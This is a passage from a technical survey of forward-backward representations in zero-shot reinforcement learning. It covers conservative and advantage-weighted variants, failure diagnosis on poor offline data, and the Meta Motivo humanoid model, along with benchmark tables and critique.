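*Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this approach with relaxing the assumption of linear rewards, at the price of a discrete codebook of policies. For continuous control, however, Agarwal and colleagues split each basis function into a part for the starting point and a part for the destination, and used the second part as features for rewards. With 128 coordinates and five seeds, the average returns were:

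| | Laplacian | FB | Proto Successor Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 137 | 595 | 689 |
| Cheetah | 317 | 586 | 626 |
| Quadruped | 601 | 569 | 619 |
| Point mass in a maze | 501 | 427 | 514 |

The new method leads on the Walker only because of the flip task, where it scored 641 and FB scored 206. FB was slightly ahead on standing and running.

### TD-JEPA and the effect of the network

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, split the features by purpose. A *state encoder* $\phi$ keeps what the agent needs to control its body, and a *task encoder* $\psi$ supplies the vocabulary for rewards. Their example is a robot in a building, which needs its joint angles and velocities in order to move, while its tasks may depend only on the layout of the rooms. This resembles giving $B$ only chosen variables, except that training makes the choice. A predictor $T$ learns the successor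 features of $\psi$ by reducing

$$\big\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z)-\psi(s')-\gamma\,T(\phi(s'),a',z)\big\rVert^2,$$

where the last two terms come from older copies of the networks. A second predictor does the same with the two encoders exchanged. FB trains on inner products between pairs of states, whereas TD-JEPA predicts the vector itself. Under simplifying assumptions, including transitions that are equally likely in both directions, Bagatella and colleagues proved that both encoders still learn to factorize the successor measure. The agent obtains $z$ by regressing the reward on $\psi$, so the decoded reward is simply $\psi(s)^{\top}z$.

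A comparison of eight methods on 65 tasks used either the body's state or camera images as input. It included RLDP, from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), which revives the latent transition model of 2022. Without a correction, the features of different states gradually become too similar, so RLDP adds a penalty to keep them apart.

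| Tasks and input | Laplacian | RLDP | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion and point mass, body state (return) | 591 | 610 | 648 | 661 |
| Locomotion and point mass, images (return) | 293 | 526 | 456 | 629 |
| Navigation and manipulation, body state (success) | 14.8% | 27.1% | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| Navigation and manipulation, images (success) | 30.6% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 41.3% |

In the locomotion tasks, the source of the features matters much more when the input is images than when it is the body's state, which is already a compact description. Outside those image-based tasks, FB is competitive on average, but results differ widely between tasks. Using the body's state, FB succeeded in 51.6% of attempts in one ant maze and TD-JEPA in 20.2%, while in a manipulation task called "scene" FB succeeded in 12.8% and TD-JEPA in 38.4%.

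Bagatella and colleagues gave every method an explicit state encoder, even those that had not used one before, and this raised most of the older methods' scores. Such choices can affect scores more than the kind of feature does. Laplacian features averaged 613 on the Walker in the 2022 benchmark with RND data, 137 in the test by Agarwal and colleagues, and 770 in the test by Bagatella and colleagues. A gap of 50 or 100 points between two methods in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one kind of feature is better than the other.

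## 2023–2026: what poor offline data does to the embeddings

Most of these comparisons trained on millions of transitions from programs that explore as widely as they can. Real machines rarely supply such data. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) point out in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* that exploration can be slow, costly or dangerous, and that existing records usually come from controllers that were not designed to vary their behavior. An FB agent can train on such records and will still return a task vector for any reward. The damage is harder to see, and may be to the meaning of $B$, the predictions of $F$, or the policy.

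### Missing states and missing actions

If R never occurs in the data of the two-state example, then $\rho(R)=0$ and the optimality theorem of Touati and Ollivier no longer applies. The product $F^{\top}B(R)\,\rho(R)$ is then zero for any $F$ and $B$, even though the agent could spend all its time in R. A reward in R also has no effect on $z$, because $z$ is an average over the data. The network for $B$ still returns a vector for R, but it was never trained on R, so the vector depends on how the network extrapolates from L.

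Missing actions do damage that is harder to see. The FB loss compares the prediction for a recorded action with the prediction one step later, $\bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)$. The state $s'$ comes from the data, but the action there is the one with the highest score $F^{\top}z$, which the data may not include in that state. Taking the maximum also favors overestimates, since an untested action is most likely to be chosen when its score is too high.

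In the two-state example, let the data contain every combination except "switch" in R, with both states equally common, so that $B$ can stay as it was. Each arrival in R earns 1. If the network happens to give the missing combination a score of 3, training leads to these values:

| State and first action | In the data | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | Yes | 1 | 1.25 |
| L, switch | Yes | 2 | 2.5 |
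| R, stay | Yes | 2 | 2.5 |
| R, switch | No | 1 | 3 |

The error has spread to the recorded actions that lead to R, whose target is now $1+\tfrac12\cdot3=2.5$ because the agent would switch next. No recorded step begins with the missing combination, so no update lowers its score. An agent that starts in R will keep leaving and coming back, for a return of $\tfrac23$ instead of 2. In a neural network the scores also share parameters, so raising the recorded ones can raise the missing one further.

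Researchers call such actions *out-of-distribution*, and *bootstrapping* means using one prediction as the target for another. FB has the same problem as ordinary offline learning, but for every $z$ instead of a single task.

The task vector has not changed, so it still decodes to the right goal, but the behavior is wrong.

### Reward labels from other states

Even with perfect networks, the user can compute the wrong $z$ if the reward labels come from somewhere other than the training data, such as a robot's most recent shift. The covariance correction of Touati and Ollivier, which repaired the earlier example with 90% of the labels from R, fits into one formula. With $\rho'$ for the distribution of the labeled states, it is

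$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[BB^{\top}]\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[BB^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[rB].$$

If the labels come from the training distribution, the two matrices cancel and the usual formula returns.

The correction needs labels that cover every direction of $B$. If all the labels come from R, they contain no information about the reward in L, so the second matrix has a zero on its diagonal and no inverse. If 1% come from L, the inverse exists, but the estimate of the reward in L depends on that 1%.

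A different bias remains when the reward lies outside the span of $B$. The decoded reward is the closest fit on the training data, so common states count for more than rare ones. Suppose a low-dimensional $B$ gives two states the same vector, the first state accounts for 99% of their combined visits, and only the second earns a reward of 1. The decoded reward is then 0.01 for both states. The second state's reward is almost lost because that state is rare in the data, and relabeling the same states would not recover it.

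### Penalties for untested actions

Jeen and colleagues found the overestimation in trained networks. In the maze, where no policy can score above 1,000, FB's predicted values rose as the dataset got smaller or less varied, while the real returns were low. They also removed every leftward action from a version of the maze data. The remaining actions were enough to reach both test goals, but FB reached neither after a million training steps, because it overvalued the actions missing from the data.

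Their remedy comes from *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a method for single tasks that lowers the values of untested actions. For FB, they add this term to the loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\mu,\;z}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data},\;z}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z\big]\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that favors actions with high scores, and a further term keeps it spread over many actions. The loss therefore lowers the scores of actions that currently look best and raises the scores of actions in the data. The weight $\alpha$ is tuned automatically during training because fixed values gave fragile results. Jeen and colleagues call this method *value-conservative* FB (VC-FB). In *measure-conservative* FB (MC-FB), $B(x)$ for a random recorded state $x$ replaces the final $z$ in each product, so the penalty lowers the predicted time near $x$ instead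 of the value.

In the two-state example, the penalty would lower the score of 3 until staying in R scored higher, which is correct. But if the task is to reach L, switching is the only way out of R, and the penalty lowers its score too, because it applies to untested actions whether they are good or bad. A conservative agent that starts in R may therefore never leave.

An exact $F^{\top}B$, averaged over the data, equals the total discounted time, $1/(1-\gamma)$. MC-FB is designed to underestimate the time spent in every state after an action missing from the data, so we can no longer read its $F^{\top}B$ as a literal prediction of where the agent will spend its time.

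The main test used 17 tasks with a Walker, a Quadruped, the maze and a robot arm called Jaco. The data came from the exploration method RND, from DIAYN, which learns distinguishable skills, and from random actions. Jeen and colleagues ranked the datasets in that order by how well TD3 did with them in the maze, which they admit is an imperfect measure of quality. They then cut each one to 100,000 transitions. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results:

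| Training data | FB | MC-FB | VC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 transitions, all three sources | 99 | 136 | 148 |
| Full data, all three sources | 256 | 271 | 267 |
| Full data, RND | 389 | 396 | 390 |
| Full data, DIAYN | 269 | 283 | 280 |
| Full data, random actions | 111 | 133 | 131 |

On the small datasets, VC-FB scored about 50% more than FB, and MC-FB about 37% more. VC-FB also scored 20% more than CQL, which trained a separate agent for each task using that task's rewards. But VC-FB closed only about a third of the gap between FB's scores on the small and full datasets, since a penalty can stop the agent from relying on invented values but can't supply missing experience.

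The gain also depended on the source of the data. With small RND datasets, VC-FB scored 2.5 times as high as FB, while with 100,000 random transitions nearly every method did badly. A goal-reaching baseline, GC-IQL, did well in the maze and with the arm but worse than all the zero-shot methods at locomotion. For locomotion, its goal had to be the single labeled state with the highest reward, and one state is a poor description of a task like running.

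On D4RL, a benchmark whose data come mostly from agents pursuing one task, the conservative variants of FB scored higher than FB but still below CQL. FB reached 10% of CQL's score, MC-FB 56% and VC-FB 68%. Jeen and colleagues suspect that such narrow data need a more careful choice of $\alpha$.

The penalty in VC-FB uses randomly drawn task vectors. When Jeen and colleagues replaced these with vectors $B(x)$ of recorded states, the score on the small datasets fell from 148 to 108. They attribute the drop to small datasets having too few states for their vectors to cover the space of tasks. The penalty then leaves overestimates in place for tasks that no recorded state resembles.

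### The dispute over FB's failures

In 2024, two papers on rival methods reported very poor results for FB. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, by Park, Kreiman and Levine, introduced HILP, which learns an embedding whose distances approximate the number of steps between states. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, by Frans, Park and colleagues, introduced FRE, which trains on randomly generated rewards and learns to identify a new reward from a few samples.

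Cetin, Touati and Ollivier answered in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, accepting that plain FB can fail badly. In their own runs, its scores on nine D4RL locomotion datasets totalled 201, against 693 for IQL, a standard offline method that learns one task at a time. They attributed the failure to missing offline-learning techniques, which single-task agents also need on such data.

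Their main change leaves the FB loss alone and alters how the policy learns. Plain FB moves the policy towards the action with the highest score, whether or not the data contain it. With *advantage weighting*, the policy imitates recorded actions, and copies some more strongly than others:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\log\pi(a\mid s,z)\big],\qquad w\propto\exp\!\big(A(s,a,z)/\beta\big),$$

$$A(s,a,z)=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_z}\big[F(s,a',z)^{\top}z\big].$$

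The *advantage* $A$ measures how much better the recorded action scores than the policy's usual choice. With a small $\beta$, the policy copies only the best actions, and a very large $\beta$ makes the method plain imitation. The trained agent samples 50 actions from this policy and takes the one with the highest score. In the two-state example, the data contain no switch in R for the policy to copy, so the false score of 3 would do much less harm.

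Cetin and colleagues trained on D4RL, on RND data and on MOOD, which mixes recordings from agents that were each learning a particular task. They could therefore test on both the tasks used to collect the data and new ones.

| Training data and tasks | FB | FB with advantage weighting |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, sum of nine scores | 201 | 696 |
| MOOD, Humanoid, tasks behind the data | 7 | 597 |
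| MOOD, Humanoid, new tasks | 58 | 436 |
| MOOD, Quadruped, tasks behind the data | 433 | 809 |
| MOOD, Quadruped, new tasks | 268 | 539 |
| RND, Walker, standard tasks | 682 | 542 |
| RND, Cheetah, standard tasks | 489 | 424 |
| RND, Jaco arm, 128 dimensions | 33 | 72 |

(Letting $B$ depend on the task, the other idea in the paper, made a much smaller difference.)

The Humanoid results suggest that the factorization itself is not at fault, since the same FB loss works once the policy learns differently. But advantage weighting does not always help. It lowered the scores of the Walker and the Cheetah on RND data, and on MOOD data it cut the Cheetah's return for standing on its back leg from 732 to 419. The agents that generated the MOOD data had learned to walk and run, so it probably contained little standing to copy. The Jaco result contradicts the simple rule that advantage weighting helps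 on task recordings and hurts on exploration data.

Some of the improvement also came from a less prominent change, in which Cetin and colleagues trained two fully separate networks for $F$ and averaged their predictions. Touati and colleagues had used two versions of $F$ with shared layers and taken the lower prediction, a common guard against overestimation. Cetin and colleagues point out that a lower predicted visiting time means a lower value only where the reward is positive. Where the reward is negative, taking the lower prediction makes the value estimate optimistic. On the Quadruped's walking task, the network change alone raised the return from 318 to 764, and advantage weighting raised it to 958. On the Humanoid's walking task, the network change didn't help, with returns of 4 before and 2 after, but advantage weighting raised the return to 785.

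Differences between implementations also make the early results harder to interpret. FB failed on every HalfCheetah and Walker2D dataset in the D4RL runs by Jeen and colleagues. When Cetin and colleagues ran plain FB on D4RL, it also failed on Walker2D but matched or beat the published CQL scores on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets.

I think the evidence supports the reply's narrower claim, that plain FB collapses on narrow data mostly because of problems with offline policy learning. It does not settle whether FB is better than HILP or FRE, because Cetin and colleagues did not run either of those methods as carefully as FB.

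*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) later compared FB with HILP on RND data and reported average returns over 16 tasks of 592.5 for FB and 538.5 for HILP. But RND data are exploration data, and FB had never looked weak on those.

### Practice tasks taken from recorded behavior

Advantage weighting and conservatism both change what the agent learns from a given practice task. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) changes the tasks instead. In a high-dimensional space, random directions are nearly at right angles to any small set of directions. If an agent's possible behaviors differ along only a few directions of the feature space, most random tasks give all of them almost the same return, so the agent learns little from comparing them.

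For vectors $z$ of length 1, Bendib and colleagues proved that the variance of the return across policies, averaged over random tasks, is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\operatorname{Var}_\pi J(\pi,z)\big]=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i,$$

where $J(\pi,z)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on task $z$, and the $\lambda_i$ measure how much behaviors vary along each independent direction. If two directions have variance 1 and the rest have none, the result is 0.04 for $d=50$ and 0.002 for $d=1000$. The shrinkage depends on the scale, however. On the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ that FB implementations normally use, the factor $1/d$ cancels. The argument then has to be that the useful differences are small compared with the noise in training, which the formula does not show.

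Their alternative takes short stretches of recorded behavior and computes a task vector for each one:

$$z_\tau=\frac{\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)}{\big\lVert\sum_t\gamma^t\varphi(s_t)\big\rVert}.$$

This is the direction that gives the stretch $\tau$ its highest possible score. They fit a smooth distribution to 10,000 such vectors and draw the practice tasks from it. Unlike a random direction, each of the original vectors comes from a piece of behavior that a person can watch, but that behavior may not be the best one for its vector.

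The change raised performance by 20% on average across the Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped and several kinds of features, including FB's. With random tasks, performance on the Cheetah and Walker fell almost to failure at 750 and 1,000 dimensions, but it stayed much higher with the new sampling. Using the recorded vectors directly helped less than drawing from the smooth distribution, and vectors from whole episodes did worse than random ones on the Walker and Quadruped. The Quadruped may spend most of a full episode lying on its back after a fall.

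The baseline drew all its tasks at random, whereas the usual FB recipe already sets half of them to $B(s)$ for recorded states, so the gain over that recipe may be smaller. The datasets were also large, with ten million RND transitions each, so the method's effect on poor data is still unknown. It may work less well there because behaviors that are rare in the data will also be rare among the practice tasks, as Bendib and colleagues acknowledge.

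### Correcting z after training

Asadulaev and colleagues keep the trained networks fixed and change only $z$. Their example is a point moving inside a ring, with data dense near the inner edge and sparse further out. The test rewards form a square, two circles and a cross. When they decoded FB's task vectors, the shapes were smooth and blurred, and the fit followed the dense part of the data. Vectors from their own method, ZOL, gave recognizable shapes with the same $B$, so the networks could represent the goals better than they did with the standard formula for $z$.

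ZOL judges a candidate $z$ by where its policy would go. FB already contains an estimate of this. With $W_z$ for the average of $F(s_0,\pi_z(s_0),z)$ over starting states, the time the policy spends near $s$, relative to the data, is

$$w_z(s)\approx(1-\gamma)\,W_z^{\top}B(s).$$

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in L and goes to R has $w_z=0$ in L and $w_z=2$ in R, because it spends all its time in R, which makes up half of the data. Multiplying each recorded reward by this weight and averaging gives the agent's average reward per step, which is 1, without running the agent.

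ZOL starts from the usual $z_r$ and adjusts it step by step to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[w_z(s)\,(r(s)-\bar r)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. Penalties keep the weights from becoming extreme and keep $z$ close to its starting point.

On the 16 RND tasks, the average return rose about 6%, from 592.5 to 627.2. Cheetah's running return rose from 125 to 190, while returns on most Walker tasks barely changed. On eight harder navigation and manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 45% to 47%, but it fell on three of them. Asadulaev and colleagues chose the settings separately for each RND task, which may account for much of the gain. When they changed the settings for all tasks together, the averages stayed between about 594 and 596, close to plain FB.

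The correction also relies on $F$'s predictions, which poor data makes less accurate. If $F$ is wrong about an untested action, $w_z$ is wrong too. In the example with the missing switch, an agent starting in R has a predicted time of 3 in R. ZOL rescales its weights to average 1, so if the predicted time in L is close to zero, the faulty policy looks like a perfect one.

The ring result is encouraging for reading task vectors as goals, because the adjusted $z$ decoded to a reward closer to the true goal. But adjusting $z$ for return does not guarantee this, as the clock example showed. Asadulaev and colleagues show decoded rewards only for the ring, and they do not measure how well those rewards match the true one.

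### Noisy observations and changed dynamics

Unreliable sensors can also make data poor. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added random noise to the Walker's states and fed them to different networks to separate two ways this harms FB. If only $B$ receives the noisy states, the agent misidentifies the task. If only $F$ and the policy receive them, the agent identifies the task correctly but misjudges its own state. If all three receive them, both failures occur. Jeen proposes adding a memory that condenses recent observations and actions, so that the networks do not depend on a single unreliable reading.

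The same memory can help when the robot's dynamics change. Jeen trained agents in simulations with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at the usual values, which are within the training range, and at twice the usual values, which are outside it. Without a memory, $F$ gets the same input for a light robot and a heavy one, so it can only average their futures. The decoded reward $B(s)^{\top}z$ does not change with the robot's mass, so it cannot be used to detect that the predictions no longer fit. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, by Bobrin and colleagues (2025), also extends FB to changing dynamics.

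### Finding the part that failed

A low return does not reveal whether $B$, $F$, $z$ or the policy is at fault. Several experiments can narrow it down:

| Experiment | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Compare decoded and true rewards on the same recorded states | A mismatch points to $B$ or to the calculation of $z$ |
| Keep the networks and search for a better $z$ | A large gain points to the calculation of $z$ |
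| Keep $B$ and train a new $F$ and policy on broader data | Recovery clears $B$ |
| Keep $F$ and $B$ and restrict the agent to recorded actions | Recovery points to untested actions |
| Run the agent and compare its visits with $F^{\top}B$ | A mismatch points to the predictions |

Researchers have tried some of the items on this list. Bendib and colleagues froze FB's $B$ and trained a new policy with it, which slightly improved performance. This rules out $B$ as the problem on large exploration datasets, but not on poor ones. The small gains from ZOL suggest that calculating $z$ is a minor problem on the same kind of data.

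For narrow data, the Humanoid results strongly suggest that untested actions are the problem. But Cetin and colleagues retrained all the networks with the new policy, so the results do not show that $F$ and $B$ were sound before. The policy's actions enter the targets of the FB loss, so a bad policy can spoil both embeddings. Cetin and colleagues' measurements hint that it does. When they summed the decoded rewards $B(s_t)^{\top}z$ along trajectories, plain FB overestimated the real return, and advantage weighting made the decoded rewards more accurate. If each agent produced its own trajectories, however, the difference may have arisen because the plain agent reached states where $B$ was unreliable. Evaluating both versions of $B$ on the same states would settle this.

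The data also affect which goals the features can express. Cetin and colleagues gave Laplacian features the same advantage weighting as FB. With MOOD data, Laplacian features scored 706 on the Cheetah tasks used to generate the data, close to FB's 749, but 337 on new tasks, where FB scored 661. For a headstand, they scored 7 and FB scored 850. These results suggest that Laplacian features stay close to the behavior that produced the data. FB's $B$ seems to depend less on that behavior because it has to serve many policies.

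Embeddings from very poor data may not even be a useful starting point for further training. Jeen took models trained on 100,000 random transitions and continued their training on the full RND data. After 250,000 steps, they were no better than models trained from scratch.

A decoded goal can therefore look right while the behavior fails, as in the example with the missing switch. Adding up the predicted times after an action takes little compute and would have caught that case. The total should be $1/(1-\gamma)$ for any action, which is 2 in the example, but the network predicted a time of 3 in R alone. This check works only if $B$ can represent a constant, and it does not suit MC-FB, which is designed to lower the totals.

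It also misses errors that leave the total unchanged. Suppose the task is to reach L, the agent starts in R, and the network predicts the same result for switching as for staying. The times still add up to 2 and the vector still decodes to the right goal, but the agent has no reason to leave R. The data contain no switch from R, so the mistake can be found only by trying one.

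## 2024–2026: Meta Motivo and humanoids prompted through the embedding

A simulator lets an agent try actions missing from its recordings, but on a humanoid body this alone helps surprisingly little. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) let plain FB collect its own experience with a simulated human body. The agent learned to get roughly upright but couldn't stay standing, and it reached none of 50 target poses. The researchers then added recordings of human movement to the training, in a method called FB-CPR, and produced Meta Motivo. It is a *behavioral foundation model*, a policy trained once without task rewards and then prompted with a reward, a goal pose or a motion. Each prompt becomes a vector $z$ in the same space.

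### Why a body is harder than a maze

The simulated body has 23 actuated parts. Its state is a list of 358 numbers for posture, orientation and velocity, and the policy sets 69 joint targets 30 times a second. Plain FB explores only by adding random noise to these targets. Standing requires coordinating dozens of joints, so the body will mostly fall, and much of the data will show it falling or lying down. $B$ learns to distinguish these states, the practice tasks involve them, and the policies trained on those tasks collect more of the same data.

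Rewarding variety did not break this loop. Tirinzoni and colleagues also tried METRA, an exploration method that trains an agent to behave in ways that differ as much as possible. The agent learned to lie still on the floor in different positions, which counted as success by METRA's measure.

A broad dataset was not enough either. When the researchers gave the advantage-weighted version of FB all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected, it did much worse than that agent.

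### The FB-CPR objective

The recordings come from AMASS, a collection of motion-capture data in which people walk, dance, throw and do everyday chores. Training used 8,902 clips totaling 29 hours. The clips contain only body positions and orientations, from which the researchers estimated velocities. They don't include the actions that produced the movements, so the agent has to learn those itself.

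Each short stretch $\tau$ of a clip first gets a vector of its own. Pirotta and colleagues had proposed the formula in 2024 for imitating demonstrations. It is the average of $B$ over the frames, rescaled to length $\sqrt d$:

$$z_\tau\propto\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}B(s_i).$$

The networks for $F$ and $B$ keep the usual FB loss. The policy now maximizes a sum of two values:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\,s,\,a\sim\pi_z(s)}\big[F(s,a,z)^{\top}z+\alpha\,Q_{\text{style}}(s,a,z)\big].$$

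The product $F^{\top}z$ is the value of the action for the task $z$, as in plain FB. $Q_{\text{style}}$ is the discounted total of a *style reward*, which is high when the agent's states resemble those in clips with a similar vector. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 times the typical size of $F^{\top}z$, so that neither term dominates the other when the scale changes.

The style reward comes from a *discriminator*, a network $D(s,z)$ that estimates the probability that a state $s$, labeled with $z$, came from a clip and not from the agent. It learns by minimizing

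$$\mathcal L(D)=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\big[\log D(s,z_\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,z)\big)\big].$$

For the best possible discriminator, $D=p_{\text{clips}}/(p_{\text{clips}}+p_{\text{agent}})$, where each $p$ describes how often a pair $(s,z)$ occurs. The style reward is therefore

$$r_{\text{style}}(s,z)=\log\frac{D(s,z)}{1-D(s,z)}\approx\log\frac{p_{\text{clips}}(s,z)}{p_{\text{agent}}(s,z)}.$$

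The style reward is positive where the clips visit a state more often than the agent does, and negative where the agent visits it more often. Its average over the agent's states is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so an agent that earns more style reward on average visits states more like those in the clips.

The discriminator needs $z$ as an input because a policy for walking could otherwise earn style reward by dancing. When the discriminator ignored $z$, the humanoid followed motions less accurately but did about as well on reward tasks. In a smaller test on the two-legged Walker, ignoring $z$ raised performance on reward tasks from 71% of a specialist's return to 77%. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that this is because the Walker's demonstrations came from trained agents and were all fairly similar, whereas human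 clips vary so much that each policy has to be matched to particular ones.

In the two-state example, the extra term can shape the agent's behavior even when the decoded reward is the same in both states. Suppose a clip alternates between L and R. The average of $B(L)$ and $B(R)$ is $(\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2},\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2})$, which decodes to a reward of 1 in both states, so every policy is equally good at the task. If the agent stays in R, where the clip spends only half its time, the style reward there is $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$, while in L, which the agent never visits, it is very large. The agent will therefore start to leave R, and if we ignore the discount, it stops gaining once it divides its time between the two states as the clip does.

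$F$ still predicts the policy the agent follows, so $F^{\top}z$ is still the value of that policy for the decoded reward. But the policy no longer chooses the action with the highest $F^{\top}z$, so the theorem that made it optimal does not apply. The agent in effect pursues the decoded reward plus a multiple of $r_{\text{style}}(s,z)$, and the decoding formula recovers only the first term. The style reward is also a function of the state, so one could plot it alongside the decoded reward.

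Both terms are necessary in practice. Without $F^{\top}z$ in the policy's objective, the humanoid got worse at earning rewards and at following motions. In the standard recipe, 60% of the practice vectors come from clips, 20% are $B(s)$ for states the agent has visited, and 20% are random. Practicing on clips alone lowered reward scores without improving imitation, and practicing on random vectors alone was much worse for everything.

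### How a reward, a pose and a motion become vectors

After training, the user computes $z$ in one of three ways and rescales it to length $\sqrt d$, with $d=256$:

| Prompt | Vector before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Reward $r$ | Average of $e^{10\,r(s)}\,r(s)\,B(s)$ over 100,000 states from training |
| Goal pose $g$ | $B(g)$, with all velocities in $g$ set to zero |
| Motion | Sum of $B$ over roughly the next 0.3 seconds of the clip, computed again at every step |

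The motion prompt is a sequence of vectors, each specifying the next moment of the clip. No single $z$ represents a whole dance, so someone who inspects one vector will see at most a posture and a velocity.

The reward prompt differs from the standard formula by the factor $e^{10r}$. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that this weighting worked better than ordinary regression, probably because the training data contain such varied behavior. Averaging $e^{10r}rB$ is the same as applying the standard formula to the reward $\tilde r=r\,e^{10r}$, so decoding $z$ gives an approximation of $\tilde r$ rather than $r$. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. A state with a reward of 0.5 counts about 1/300 as much as a state with a reward of 1, and a state with a reward of 0.9 counts about a third as much.

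The decoded reward $\tilde r$ keeps the states in the same order, so a plot of it would still peak in the right place, but it changes the tradeoffs over time. A steady reward of 0.9 has a higher average under $r$ than a reward that alternates between 1 and 0 (0.9 against 0.5), but a lower average under $\tilde r$ (about 7,300 against 11,000). An agent that maximized the reward decoded from this vector would therefore wrongly choose the alternating one.

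Many of the test rewards penalize large control actions, but $B$ takes only states as input, so the embedding $z$ cannot encode that penalty. Any restraint in the humanoid's movements comes from the motion clips.

### Scores, naturalness and failures

The main test used 45 rewards, 50 goal poses and 990 motion clips held out from training. The rewards were for behaviors such as walking sideways at a certain speed, standing with one hand high, crawling, jumping and doing the splits. A goal counted as reached if the body came close enough to the pose at any time in 300 steps. Motion tracking counted as successful only if the body stayed close to the clip for its entire length.

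Some of the comparison methods are retrained for each task: TD3 for rewards and poses, and PHC, a motion-tracking method, for clips. Goal-TD3 is a single agent trained to reach any pose. ASE is the most similar to Meta Motivo, since it also learns from clips and can be given new rewards, but its discriminator doesn't depend on $z$ and its features come from a method for discovering distinguishable skills.

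| Method | Return on rewards (maximum 300) | Poses reached | Held-out clips tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for each task | 250 | 98% | 94% |
| Goal-TD3 | – | 44% | 91% |
| ASE | 106 | 22% | 40% |
| Plain FB | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 180 | 66% | 84% |

The difference between plain FB and FB-CPR is much larger than any gap between feature types in the earlier benchmarks, and almost all of it comes from the clips. With FB-CPR, labeling states with a new reward, computing $z$ and running a 300-step episode took about 12 seconds. A planner with access to the true simulator scored 18% higher but needed at least half an hour for the same episode.

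The gap to TD3 partly reflects a difference in aims. Fifty people compared videos of TD3 and FB-CPR on every reward and pose without knowing which was which. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, but found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. For poses, the figures were 69% and 6%. TD3 tends to collect reward in fast, strange ways that nobody intended. Some raters called FB-CPR human-like even when they thought it had failed.

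The naturalness creates a new difficulty in inferring the goal from the behavior. Tirinzoni and colleagues defined "run" as moving at more than about 1.4 meters per second in any direction. The humanoid ran straight ahead in a normal human style, probably because most people in the clips do. Neither the direction nor the style is part of the reward, so neither will appear in the decoded reward, but an observer would reasonably conclude that the goal was to run forward.

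Most of the failures were near the ground. The smaller model always reached the T-pose and a high crouch, but never managed to sit with its hands on its legs, lie on its side or hold a push-up. It usually got part of the way. The sitting pose, for example, scored 0.59 on a measure of closeness that is 1 within the success threshold and falls to 0 at twice that distance. The vector for a pose is $B(g)$ by definition, so the user had specified the goal correctly. Either the policy could not achieve it or $B$ could not distinguish the pose from nearby ones.

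Tirinzoni and colleagues also report unnatural movement when the body falls or stands, and poor results on any task far from the recorded motions. The model receives information only about its own body, so it can't navigate a room or handle objects. With vectors of 32 or 64 coordinates, it never learned cartwheels, backflips or yoga poses, while with 512 the embedding $B$ collapsed and performance fell. They attribute the collapse to network and batch sizes that they had not adjusted for longer vectors.

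### Do prompts for the same behavior land together?

To see how the space is organized, Tirinzoni and colleagues mapped it with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They chose five kinds of motion: jumping, running, walking, crawling, and headstands or cartwheels. For each kind, they picked one typical clip and other clips with similar movements. They embedded the middle of each clip with the formula for $z_\tau$ and added one reward prompt per kind, such as the reward for moving at a running speed.

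The clips formed separate clusters, and each reward was in the cluster of the matching motion. Tirinzoni and colleagues conclude that training aligns motions and rewards in one space. This is the most direct evidence so far that different types of prompts for the same behavior have similar embeddings. The map did not include goal poses, so the evidence covers only two of the three prompt types.

I think the map is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers selected the clips in a cluster because their body positions were similar, and any reasonably smooth function of the body's state will give similar vectors to similar states. The match between rewards and motions also follows partly from the formulas. The vector for a running clip is an average of $B$ over running states, and the vector for a running reward is an average of $B$ over high-reward states, which are also running states.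 An untrained network in place of $B$ might therefore put the two vectors close together as well, but Tirinzoni and colleagues did not include one for comparison.

The map also doesn't show what the agent will do. A vector inside the running cluster might select a policy that falls over, and the only way to find out is to run the policy. The map has just five rewards, all chosen to represent their clusters, so we can't tell how often a reward would land in the wrong place. A stronger test would take many rewards, poses and clips for the same behaviors, measure the angles between their vectors in all 256 dimensions, and repeat this with an untrained $B$.

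Even perfectly labeled clusters would leave much of the embedding space unnamed. When the researchers ran the policies for random vectors and compared the resulting movements with the motion clips, most did not closely match any clip. This is useful for an agent that has to handle new tasks, but it means that the nearest labeled motion may be a poor description of what an unfamiliar $z$ will produce.

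### What interpolation shows

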